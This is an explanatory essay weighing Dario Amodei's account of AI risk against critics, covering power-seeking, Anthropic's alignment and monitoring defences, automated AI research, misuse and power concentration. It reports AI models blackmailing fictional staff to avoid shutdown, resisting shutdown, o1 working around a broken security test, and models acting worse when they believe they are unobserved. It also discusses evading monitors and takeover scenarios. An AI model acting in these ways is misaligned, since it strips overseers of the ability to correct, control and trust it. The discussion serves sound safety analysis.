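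Experiments on shutdown are harder to interpret. In one, when researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Amodei says models from all the other major developers often did the same. 80,000 Hours, in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, also cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reporting that incomplete tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, because a model can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. But stories are full of threatened machines and cornered people who fight back, so a model playing a character might do the same, and we can't tell from the resistance alone which explanation is correct.

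*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the book's supplement, uses a case that has less to do with self-preservation. OpenAI's o1 model took a computer security test in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test meant the machine wasn't running, so o1 found its own way to start it and get the text. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and they say this driven behaviour comes automatically with the skill. In Amodei's version of their argument, persistence learned on one kind of problem can carry over to another. The case supports that claim, but it doesn't show that o1 wanted power.

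Shapira thinks the study of AI personalities misses the more dangerous part of an AI. He compares an AI to a car, in which the personality steers and what he calls a "goal engine" finds the actions most likely to achieve a given goal. Which plan is most likely to work depends on the world, not on the AI's personality. Even a kind AI needs such an engine to predict what a ruthless opponent might do. As developers improve the engine, it will find better plans for harmful goals as well as useful ones.

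Stewart imagines a war between a general who has won real battles and an actor who has played one convincingly in films. He expects the real general to win. He argues that a country of geniuses would likewise need to be good at getting results, however well it performed a character. Stewart also doubts that anyone knows whether a model's motives are humanlike, since researchers mostly observe its behaviour. Users can already trick models into abandoning their usual personas, which suggests to him that the character is a thin layer over something else.

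The car analogy makes it plausible that a capable AI could find a plan for taking over, but it doesn't show that the AI would carry it out. Shapira concedes that the personality might brake or turn the wheel, and even that training might produce a perfect driver. He then argues that someone could replace that driver by changing a few lines of code, and that users will want a version that just gets the job done. Those are real dangers, but they come from what people might do with the engine, whereas Amodei's section on autonomy is about whether an AI would seek power when nobody had told it to.

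Shapira's argument requires the planning engine to have something like aims of its own. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that being good at long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as behaving as though one wants things. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is, for practical purposes, trying to win. A LessWrong commenter objects that a system might be good at finding the action that would maximise paperclips without wanting paperclips itself, and might do just as well if someone asked it about staples next. Such a system has a planning engine, but we can't infer from that what it would do if nobody asked it anything.

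Even a mostly humanlike persona wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, warns against assuming that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, because the good behaviour has many possible reasons, most of which don't lead to a good future for humanity. This weakens any inference from Claude's pleasant manner to its motives, though it isn't evidence that the motives are bad.

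### Whether a capable AI has to be a consequentialist

Mowshowitz argues that power-seeking doesn't require consequentialism. He thinks an AI that followed virtue ethics would conclude that growing more powerful is good, and so would one that followed moral rules, unless its designers had made it "effectively be rather dumb". He also expects the psychological complexity that Amodei describes to disappear, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something.

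Mowshowitz shows that other kinds of ethics can lead to power-seeking, but not that they must. Many people consider a hunger for power a vice, and a rule against seizing it could work like the penalty in the paperclip example without making an AI stupid at everything else. A virtuous AI might want more influence to do more good, but it might also think that taking control from people is wrong.

Another LessWrong commenter, defending a position like Amodei's, says research on expertise finds that novices reason laboriously from goals to actions, while experts have learned to see the right move and make it. A programming AI might work the way experts do. It could understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, and still just write the software, because its training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists.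 The commenter admits that people also do things that need deliberate planning, such as landing on the Moon, and wouldn't want to risk building such an AI based on this argument alone.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees with Amodei about current models but still reaches the pessimists' conclusion. Byrnes works on the safety of a possible future kind of AI that would learn somewhat as brains do. He believes only two explanations work for how an AI can do something impressive. One is imitation, in which the AI learns what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is consequentialism, in which it searches for actions that will bring about the outcomes it aims for.

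Byrnes thinks today's language models aren't ruthless because they get almost all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position might invent whole new sciences, as their ancestors did. He thinks today's language models would fail, because they would need a way to decide which new ideas were worth keeping, and only a consequentialist process could do this reliably for centuries. He thinks developers will either find a way to add such a process to language models or reach superintelligence by another method that relies on one.

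He expects such a process to make innocent goals dangerous. An AI that thinks it is good for someone to be happy might forcibly drug them to maximise the probability that they are happy. One that thinks lying is bad might learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says people who worked with goal-seeking algorithms before language models became dominant know this behaviour from experience. His argument therefore has some of the practical evidence that Amodei accuses theorists of lacking, although that evidence comes from a different kind of AI.

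A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that people are consequentialists who can invent things, yet most of them aren't ruthless, because they also have social instincts. An AI that began by imitating people might keep something like those instincts as it became better at planning. The commenter adds that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, so papers about earlier models may no longer show where current abilities come from. Byrnes agrees that evolution made humans less ruthless, and he hopes developers can do the same for AI, but he says nobody yet knows how. He also expects the influence of imitation to fade as an AI learns more by itself.

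Amodei's persona argument is therefore much stronger as a description of current language models than as a forecast. He expects powerful AI to resemble them, though he allows for other designs, and he may be right that it will still have a humanlike character. But his definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and working alone for weeks. He also says that as models improve, they stay coherent for longer and so can finish longer tasks. His rejection of the pessimists' conclusion depends on humanlike character surviving this change, and most of his evidence comes from models that haven't gone through it.

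### The route to catastrophe that Amodei accepts

After rejecting the simple argument, Amodei describes a "more moderate and more robust version" that does worry him. In this version, models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first to a few people and eventually perhaps to everyone. He thinks intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control are enough to make existential danger plausible, even if no one knows exactly how it will happen.

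Amodei gives examples that don't depend on a model calculating that power would be useful. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs are supposed to rebel. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could achieve as one. He compares the risk to a human upbringing that goes wrong. Most people learn not to hurt others, but biology, mistreatment or a bad environment leads a few to do terrible harm. He says AI could become a much more powerful version of such a person.

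Some people object that researchers provoke bad behaviour by putting models in unnatural situations. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. For instance, developers tell a model to obey people and not to do certain bad things, and the model then sees many people do those things. He thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps. Developers can fix the ones they find, but may discover others too late, especially once AI becomes more powerful than people and has many new ways to act or to hide what it is doing.

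Amodei's moderate account of how things go wrong is compatible with a high risk as well as a low one, so his optimism has to come from his belief that developers will find and fix enough of the traps. If each of 100 independently trained models had a 1% chance of developing a dangerous character, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Real models aren't independent, because companies share training methods, and one bad model might not cause a catastrophe, but the example shows how small risks can add up.

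Mowshowitz calls the moderate version "extremely modest and obvious", since it is only the claim that powerful AI could get out of control. He thinks it is inevitable by default that some copies of an AI will become misaligned and that this will make some of them more effective. One LessWrong commenter finds Amodei's examples too specific, and says they are conveniently the kind of problem Anthropic is well placed to catch. The commenter also argues that an AI with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough to do what its developers wanted, and that even if it were, someone else could build a stronger one that did seek power.

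The two sides agree on more than Amodei's attack on the pessimists suggests. Both think that powerful AI could probably take over if it tried, that training is unpredictable, and that AI might exterminate humanity without anyone telling it to. The remaining disagreement is that Amodei explicitly rejects the claim that something will go wrong by default, while the pessimists think catastrophe is likely unless someone makes a breakthrough or people stop building it.

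How far to trust Anthropic's attempt to give Claude a good character also depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from bad personas, a good character addresses the cause. If it comes from planning itself, a good character has to restrain a planner that keeps getting better, and Shapira and Byrnes doubt that it will. The good behaviour of today's models doesn't show which explanation is right, because Byrnes and Mowshowitz also expect today's models to behave more like characters than like ruthless planners.

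## Whether its alignment plan would work on much more capable AI

Amodei thinks developers can find and fix enough of what goes wrong in training, and he proposes four kinds of defence against autonomy risks. Companies can train a model to have a good character, look inside it for problems, and monitor how it behaves in use while telling the public what they find. Governments can pass laws that hold every company to a standard. The pessimists mostly think these defences are worth pursuing. Greenblatt objects that they have been tested only on today's models, and that much stronger systems could follow soon after AI takes over AI research.

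### How the four defences work

Anthropic trains Claude with a method it calls Constitutional AI, which is built around a document of values and principles. The model reads this constitution and uses it in every task during post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Earlier approaches relied on lists of rules, such as not helping someone hotwire a car. The latest constitution instead explains Anthropic's values at length, with reasons and examples, and encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person.

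Amodei gives two reasons for this. Millions of people talk to Claude about so many subjects that nobody could write a rule for every situation in advance, so the model needs values it can apply to new ones. He also expects a model with a coherent character to fall into fewer of the hidden traps in training. If models adopt personas, as he believes, the constitution gives Claude a good one to copy, much as a child might copy the virtues of characters in books.

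Anthropic's goal for 2026 is to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". Amodei calls this realistic, though he says it will take extraordinary and rapid efforts. He doesn't say how many violations "almost never" allows, or who decides what the spirit of the document requires, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded. The number matters because Claude now does so much work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If one in a million went against the constitution, there would be more than a thousand violations in that month. Most would probably be trivial, but the rate alone wouldn't show how serious the worst ones were.

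Amodei admits that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove good character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. In another experiment, researchers directly altered a test model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, and it became more misaligned.

This is one reason he wants interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers see which of the model's internal "neurons" respond to which inputs, or change some neurons and see how its behaviour changes, roughly as neuroscientists do with animal brains. They can now identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude that correspond to ideas people understand. They have also traced the steps it takes to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic has begun using these tools to check new models for deception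 and power-seeking.

Amodei compares interpretability to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will fail next month. In principle, researchers could predict what a model would do in situations they can't test, and check whether it has acquired the character described in the constitution. Mowshowitz agrees that interpretability is useful, but warns that it might stop working, or that people might think they know more than they do. This could happen if developers kept retraining a model until their tools found nothing wrong, because a model that had learned to hide a problem would pass as easily as one without it.

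Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models in real use, inside the company and, where customers allow it, outside. They would publish any problems they find so that other companies could look for the same behaviour. Anthropic already publishes a "system card", often hundreds of pages long, with each new model. Mowshowitz thinks disclosure helps but doesn't consider it a solution.

Amodei thinks laws are necessary because careless companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, and because competition will make it harder for any company to focus on safety. He would start with laws that require companies to disclose their practices. Such laws spread good habits and produce evidence, but they don't directly make a model safer, so they still depend on someone having a method that works.

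### Systems far beyond human level

Greenblatt doubts that current methods would work on systems vastly more capable than people, which is a large part of why he puts the risk of AI takeover at about 40%. He thinks that once AI can do AI research, a single year could bring many years, or possibly decades, of progress in software. The systems at the end of that year might work quite differently from the ones at the start, so today's models would provide little evidence about them. He expects the later systems to be much better at pursuing long-range goals, and thinks it may be hard to give them motives that would stop them from taking over.

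He also expects them to be hard to supervise. If such a system rewrote the software that runs a datacentre, the datacentre might work better, but engineers could study the new code for a month and still not understand why. They also wouldn't know whether the system had given itself a way around their monitoring. They would have to either trust the system or reject every change they didn't understand, which would mean losing most of its benefit.

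Each of Amodei's technical defences becomes weaker in this situation. Interpretability finds features that match concepts people already have, so it could miss important features in a system that uses concepts people lack. Monitors can only flag behaviour they recognise as bad. Amodei is fairly optimistic about the constitution because Anthropic keeps finding that training a model's character generalises well, but those findings come from models whose behaviour people can still judge. He says there is no way to be sure, and wants several independent safeguards in case one fails. That is sensible, but the safeguards could all fail at once, because people need to understand what a model is doing to notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

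Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the country of geniuses, which he thinks wouldn't stay at genius level. He expects the geniuses to quickly improve AI further, solve robotics and get more out of their computing hardware. So he thinks asking how the world would cope with them over several years is mostly the wrong question, because by then people would have passed the point of no return.

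Amodei mentions this feedback loop, but mainly to argue that powerful AI will arrive soon, and he doesn't return to it when he describes his defences. Greenblatt is right that this leaves a gap. Even if the defences work on the first country of geniuses, they will still have to work on whatever the geniuses build next, unless the geniuses come up with better defences.

Greenblatt hopes that AI systems people can still control might automate safety research, so that safety methods improve radically before far stronger systems arrive. He believes this is the main hope of the AI companies that think about these difficulties at all, though he says it could fail. One difficulty is that researchers can measure whether a model has become better at coding much more easily than whether a future model would betray them. An AI could produce a convincing safety plan that was wrong, and people would have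 to notice the error.

If this hope is justified, Amodei's defences could be valuable even if they couldn't control a superintelligence. Claude's good character would only need to last long enough for Claude to do honest and useful work on the next system. Mowshowitz doubts that relying on the constitution alone would be enough, but he too thinks it could help a lot along the way.

Amodei rejects relying entirely on well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check, as people do with each other. Companies use similar training methods, which might fail in the same way everywhere, and a few misaligned systems might have weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against. Mowshowitz adds that people can balance each other's power partly because each person can be in only one place at a time, and eventually dies. An AI can run on far more hardware than its rivals, and he expects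 its copies to coordinate almost perfectly.

### How much trial and error is possible

Stewart thinks Amodei's timeline contradicts his method. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Stewart says the AI industry predicts superhuman minds within years while suggesting there is enough time to align them by trial and error. Trial and error worked in Anthropic's experiment with cheating, where the researchers had time to find new instructions that solved the problem and Claude wasn't powerful enough to stop them.

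Two years might still allow many attempts. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, developers could train more than a dozen models in two years. But they would have only a month or two to study each one before the next was ready, and a fault that took six months to appear might by then be in several later models. Stewart's point also concerns failed attempts, because trial and error works only while people can still correct the errors, and nobody knows in advance which model will be the last one they can correct.

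### Whether Anthropic "has this covered"

Greenblatt thinks the essay strongly implies that Anthropic "has this covered" and could lead the industry by a small margin without imposing a massively unreasonable risk on the world. He disagrees, so he puts the takeover risk at about 20% even in a case favourable to Anthropic, where it is three months ahead. He guesses from the essay that Amodei's own overall estimate is about 5%.

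A LessWrong commenter replied that the essay hadn't given them this impression. Amodei writes that "the only solution is legislation" and that he is most worried about rules for society as a whole, which implies a lot of risk even if the leading company behaves responsibly. The commenter also pointed out that Amodei hardly discusses the difference between Anthropic being three months ahead and three months behind.

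But the commenter agreed with part of the criticism. In their reading, Amodei wants laws mainly to make the least responsible companies behave about as well as Anthropic, and to stop competition from forcing Anthropic to do less. That position suggests that Anthropic's own models wouldn't pose a huge risk if it could keep up its present level of effort on safety. The commenter thinks this is very plausibly false, and that Anthropic might have to choose between accepting a substantial risk that Claude takes over and putting a much larger share of its effort into safety than it does now.

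The call for legislation answers only part of Greenblatt's objection. Amodei clearly doesn't think the world is handling the problem adequately, but he attributes most of the danger in this part of the essay to other companies, whereas Greenblatt's 20% figure is for a world in which Anthropic is in the lead.

Greenblatt calls it unhealthy for an AI company to sound reassuring while believing that the risk would be very high even if it were in the lead. He expects that many of Anthropic's safety staff don't think the company has the situation under control. But if Amodei believes the risk is around 5%, he isn't using a confident tone to hide a higher estimate. He and Greenblatt disagree about how well Anthropic's methods will work, and neither shows how he would calculate the risk.

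### How many years remain

How much time is left for safety work depends on how fast AI improves. Greenblatt bases his case against Amodei's claim of "cannot possibly be more than a few years" on one of the best-known trends in the field.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Amodei mentions METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon in late 2025 was only about 27 minutes.

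A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes. To get there from 27 minutes, the horizon would have to double about 12 times, because

log₂(120,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 12.1.

If it doubles every five months, this takes about five years, which is Greenblatt's estimate. By May 2026, however, the 80% horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. From there,

log₂(120,000 ÷ 186) ≈ 9.3,

and at four months per doubling it would take only about three years. The answer also changes if one accepts 50% reliability, as Amodei's example does.

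| Starting horizon | Reliability | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes, late 2025 | 80% | 12.1 | 5 | about 5 years |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, May 2026 | 80% | 9.3 | 4 | about 3 years |
| 4 hours, late 2025 | 50% | 9.0 | 5 | just under 4 years |

The newer calculation moves the date from about the end of 2030 to the middle of 2029. But the two 80% readings come from different test suites, so they aren't on the same scale. Taken at face value, they imply that the horizon doubled almost three times in about half a year, much faster than either rate in the table. The change of tests may explain part of the difference.

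Three years fits Amodei's "a few", but five barely does, so the trend doesn't justify his claim that it "cannot possibly" take longer. Greenblatt adds that an AI could complete year-long software tasks 80% of the time and still be worse than the best human engineers. Amodei would answer that simple extrapolation underestimates progress because AI is speeding up AI research. By late 2026 there was much better evidence on this than when he wrote the essay.

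### How far AI has automated AI research

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

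In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company hadn't reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, but thought this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It acknowledged that recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control, and would make monitoring AI systems and shaping their behaviour much more important. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considered: progress might stall, people might keep directing much faster work, or AI might take over its own development entirely. Anthropic thought a stall was unlikely and saw itself on the second path, where human review of code had already become a bottleneck.

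By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but none of it was fully autonomous.

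Anthropic used Claude to help produce these figures. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research tasks, another investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated the AI's share of the work. Anthropic warns that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A general bias in the ratings could make the 26% too high or too low, but it wouldn't easily explain such a large rise in six months.

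AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress faster. In September, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, which left open whether the pace had doubled. METR published its own investigation on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes its main finding, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

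METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), but calls that figure uncertain. If the figure is right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Greenblatt, a pessimist, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His forecast was too low, and Amodei was right that the loop was speeding up.

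Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the doubling in overall progress. That number may be too high, since it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. Even if it's right, the whole project may not speed up by as much, because some work still has to wait for experiments or other people. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

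Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its data and staff, but kept the right to redact the public report and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Two years of progress in one year is still much less than the many years or decades Greenblatt fears. People remain in charge of the research, and METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's leaders expect this to change soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder, used to think AI might be building itself by the end of 2028, but Vlădescu reports that Clark now considers 2027 more likely.

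Anthropic already relies on AI for most of the supervision of its AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of these reach a human. People couldn't read every transcript, so some filter is unavoidable, but it means Anthropic's staff mostly learn about problems that other AI systems have recognised.

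Greenblatt's hope of automating safety research depends on that research keeping up with the rest of AI research, but METR's estimate covers only capabilities. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety. The share was higher, at about 12%, for research that AI was driving. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

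## Misuse, seizure of power and economic disruption

The pessimists agree with Amodei more often about the other four dangers on his list than about rogue AI. He discusses those four as if companies had already solved the problem of rogue AI. Mowshowitz accepted much of what Amodei says about them. Greenblatt's list of risks worth worrying about includes people using AI to seize power and AI driving society off course, but not terrorism or lost jobs.

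### Giving the loner an expert's skill

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone who could make a biological weapon has probably trained for years and has a career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but doesn't know how. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, tried to make biological weapons and failed. AI could remove the skill barrier by guiding an untrained person for weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer through a repair.

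Many known terrorists were well educated, which seems to count against this argument. Amodei replies that only skilled people succeed when attacks are difficult, so the record doesn't show how many unskilled people would try if they could.

By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei doesn't give the starting likelihood, so the increased likelihood could still be tiny. But he also thinks models without safeguards are nearing the point where they could help someone with a science degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process.

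Amodei proposes three kinds of defence against bioweapons. First, AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor could save money by dropping them. This is partly why he wants a second defence, government action, beginning with transparency rules, though he thinks the time for a targeted law on bioweapons may be near. He would also require companies that synthesise genes to screen their orders. The third defence is public health, including early detection, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. He expects less from this because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise a response.

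Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people who could misuse AI in this way would do so. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk across millions of people over several years is serious. Mowshowitz agrees that attackers are rare and mostly incompetent, but finds this little comfort because the damage follows a power law, in which very few events cause most of the harm.

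Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 kill ten people each, and the other kills ten million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack. But there is a 90% chance that the first 100 attacks won't include the catastrophic one, and people who judged the danger from those attacks would then see an average of ten deaths and underestimate it a thousandfold.

Mowshowitz adds that nobody can undo the release of an open model after an attack. He thinks classifiers help by making misuse "sufficiently hard and annoying", but doesn't consider this the best long-term solution. He supports transparency rules and expects it will soon make sense to legally require defences inside the most advanced systems. He is angrier than Amodei about public health, where he thinks countries are going backwards, and says he would have more respect for people who want faster AI if they campaigned for these defences.

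### Who might seize power

Amodei worries substantially more about people using AI to take or keep power. Here he fears large actors, because seizing power means overcoming everyone else, whereas small groups can cause destruction when attack is easier than defence. Dictators currently need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and personalised propaganda could remove this limit, and an AI strategist could work out how best to use all three.

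He ranks the actors by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression.

| Rank | Actor | Why Amodei fears it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese Communist Party | Strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state | China is years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | A few people could use AI to get around safeguards | Laws and norms, though some are eroding |
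| 3 | Other undemocratic states with large datacentres | They could seize the datacentres and the AI running there | Most can't develop frontier models |
| 4 | AI companies | They have datacentres, expertise and influence over huge numbers of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

Mowshowitz remarks that AI companies are "only listed fourth, behind other autocracies", and adds, "Curious." He doesn't develop the point, but says Amodei is severely limited in what he can say about companies and their ties to government.

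Amodei ranks AI companies last, just below states that would have to seize what the companies already control. That order is hard to defend on access to AI alone. His best reason for it is that a government can arrest the companies' executives, but this is reassuring only if the government understands what the companies are doing. He admits that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't enough for AI companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

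Amodei has been open about his discomfort with the concentration of power in a few AI companies, which he told an interviewer in February had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). Karpf (2026), who is outside the pessimists' circle, takes the worry further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He wants people to take Amodei's writing seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

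Mowshowitz disagrees more fundamentally with the ranking. He thinks AI is more likely to remove what made democracy work than to favour autocracy. States have needed large numbers of people to fight, work and have new ideas, and he expects powerful AI to make those people unnecessary whoever is in charge.

### Chips and limits on democracies

Amodei says that refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or datacentres may be the single most important action available, because chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and he expects the critical years to come before China can make enough of its own. He rejects the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, saying that China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime. Export controls would also give democracies more time to work on safety.

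Mowshowitz also supports the chip controls, but they don't stop anyone from stealing a finished model. Greenblatt thinks the most capable adversaries could easily steal one now. The controls would still limit the damage, because a thief would need chips to run millions of copies.

Amodei also wants to arm democracies with AI, which is why Anthropic supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. His "hard line" is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens or mass propaganda against them. He thinks existing law may not be enough to prevent this. The US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could now work out from the recordings what most citizens think. He would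 support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

Amodei is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI strategists, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

Greenblatt called this passage courageous. Mowshowitz also wants lines drawn, but says that drawing them has to be painful to work. Some critics doubt that Anthropic is the right company to draw them. The Decoder reports that they point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Selling AI to the Pentagon is consistent with Amodei's rule, but the rule then depends on Anthropic's willingness to refuse a valuable customer.

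### Whether his stance on autocracies makes a deal harder

Despite his praise, Greenblatt objects to how Amodei treats foreign autocracies. He reads Amodei as implying that democracies should use overwhelming AI power to undermine these governments' sovereignty, rather than consider offering them a share in a deal. He thinks this encourages autocracies to race harder and makes mutually beneficial agreements less likely. A government that expects a rival to use its lead against it has good reason to take safety risks to keep up.

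The essay partly supports Greenblatt's reading. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. He says he feels no animus towards China and that its own people would suffer most from AI repression. He also sees a chance of agreement on bioweapons, since dictators don't want terrorist attacks either. But he offers autocracies nothing that would make them feel safe in second place.

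Mowshowitz supports the chip controls but doesn't think "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, reaches a similar conclusion from very different politics. It accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and start an arms race. It also objects that an autocratic government isn't necessarily aggressive, and considers the United States more aggressive than China.

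Amodei could reply that he doesn't need to assume China is aggressive today. He fears that the country leading in AI could use it to extend its lead until nobody could catch up, and that even nuclear weapons might not deter that country. On this view, it is dangerous to let any unchecked government take the lead. The same argument gives China a reason to fear the United States, which Mowshowitz thinks is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

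A mathematical model offers some support for Greenblatt. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two players. The greater the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which any agreement was rational. If each side tells the other that losing would be fatal, both have less reason to sign. But this depends on what each side believes it would gain by winning, and Beijing may value powerful AI highly whatever an American executive writes.

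More direct evidence came after Amodei published a second essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress in AI but still warned against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a grave danger. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though the study tested the public rather than political leaders.

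The state-run China Daily said the proposal was meant "to blunt China's AI advance" and complained that zero-sum thinking makes cooperation harder. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper welcoming a planned dialogue with the United States on AI safety, so the hostile language evidently hadn't ended all interest in talks. China Daily also objected to the chip controls, and gentler wording wouldn't change that.

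### Jobs, wealth and influence

Amodei forecasts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He isn't describing jobs already lost. He knows that earlier machines left workers with plenty to do. When machines did 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. When machines did almost all the farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices.

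Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it is improving faster than people can retrain and can do many kinds of office work at once. If someone loses a job in finance, AI may also have taken similar jobs in law and consulting, along with any new ones. AI also seems to be advancing from less skilled to more skilled work, so it may hurt people with lower intellectual ability most, and retraining may not help them. Developers fix its weaknesses quickly, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill. Some economists would answer that people can still specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with humans could outweigh the value of their work.

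Amodei suggests collecting better data on job losses, encouraging businesses to use AI to do more instead of cutting staff, and helping displaced employees. He also wants more philanthropy and progressive taxation. He describes all these measures as ways to buy time. Current Affairs mocks him for expecting the rich to give their money away, but leaves out that he thinks the problem will ultimately require government intervention.

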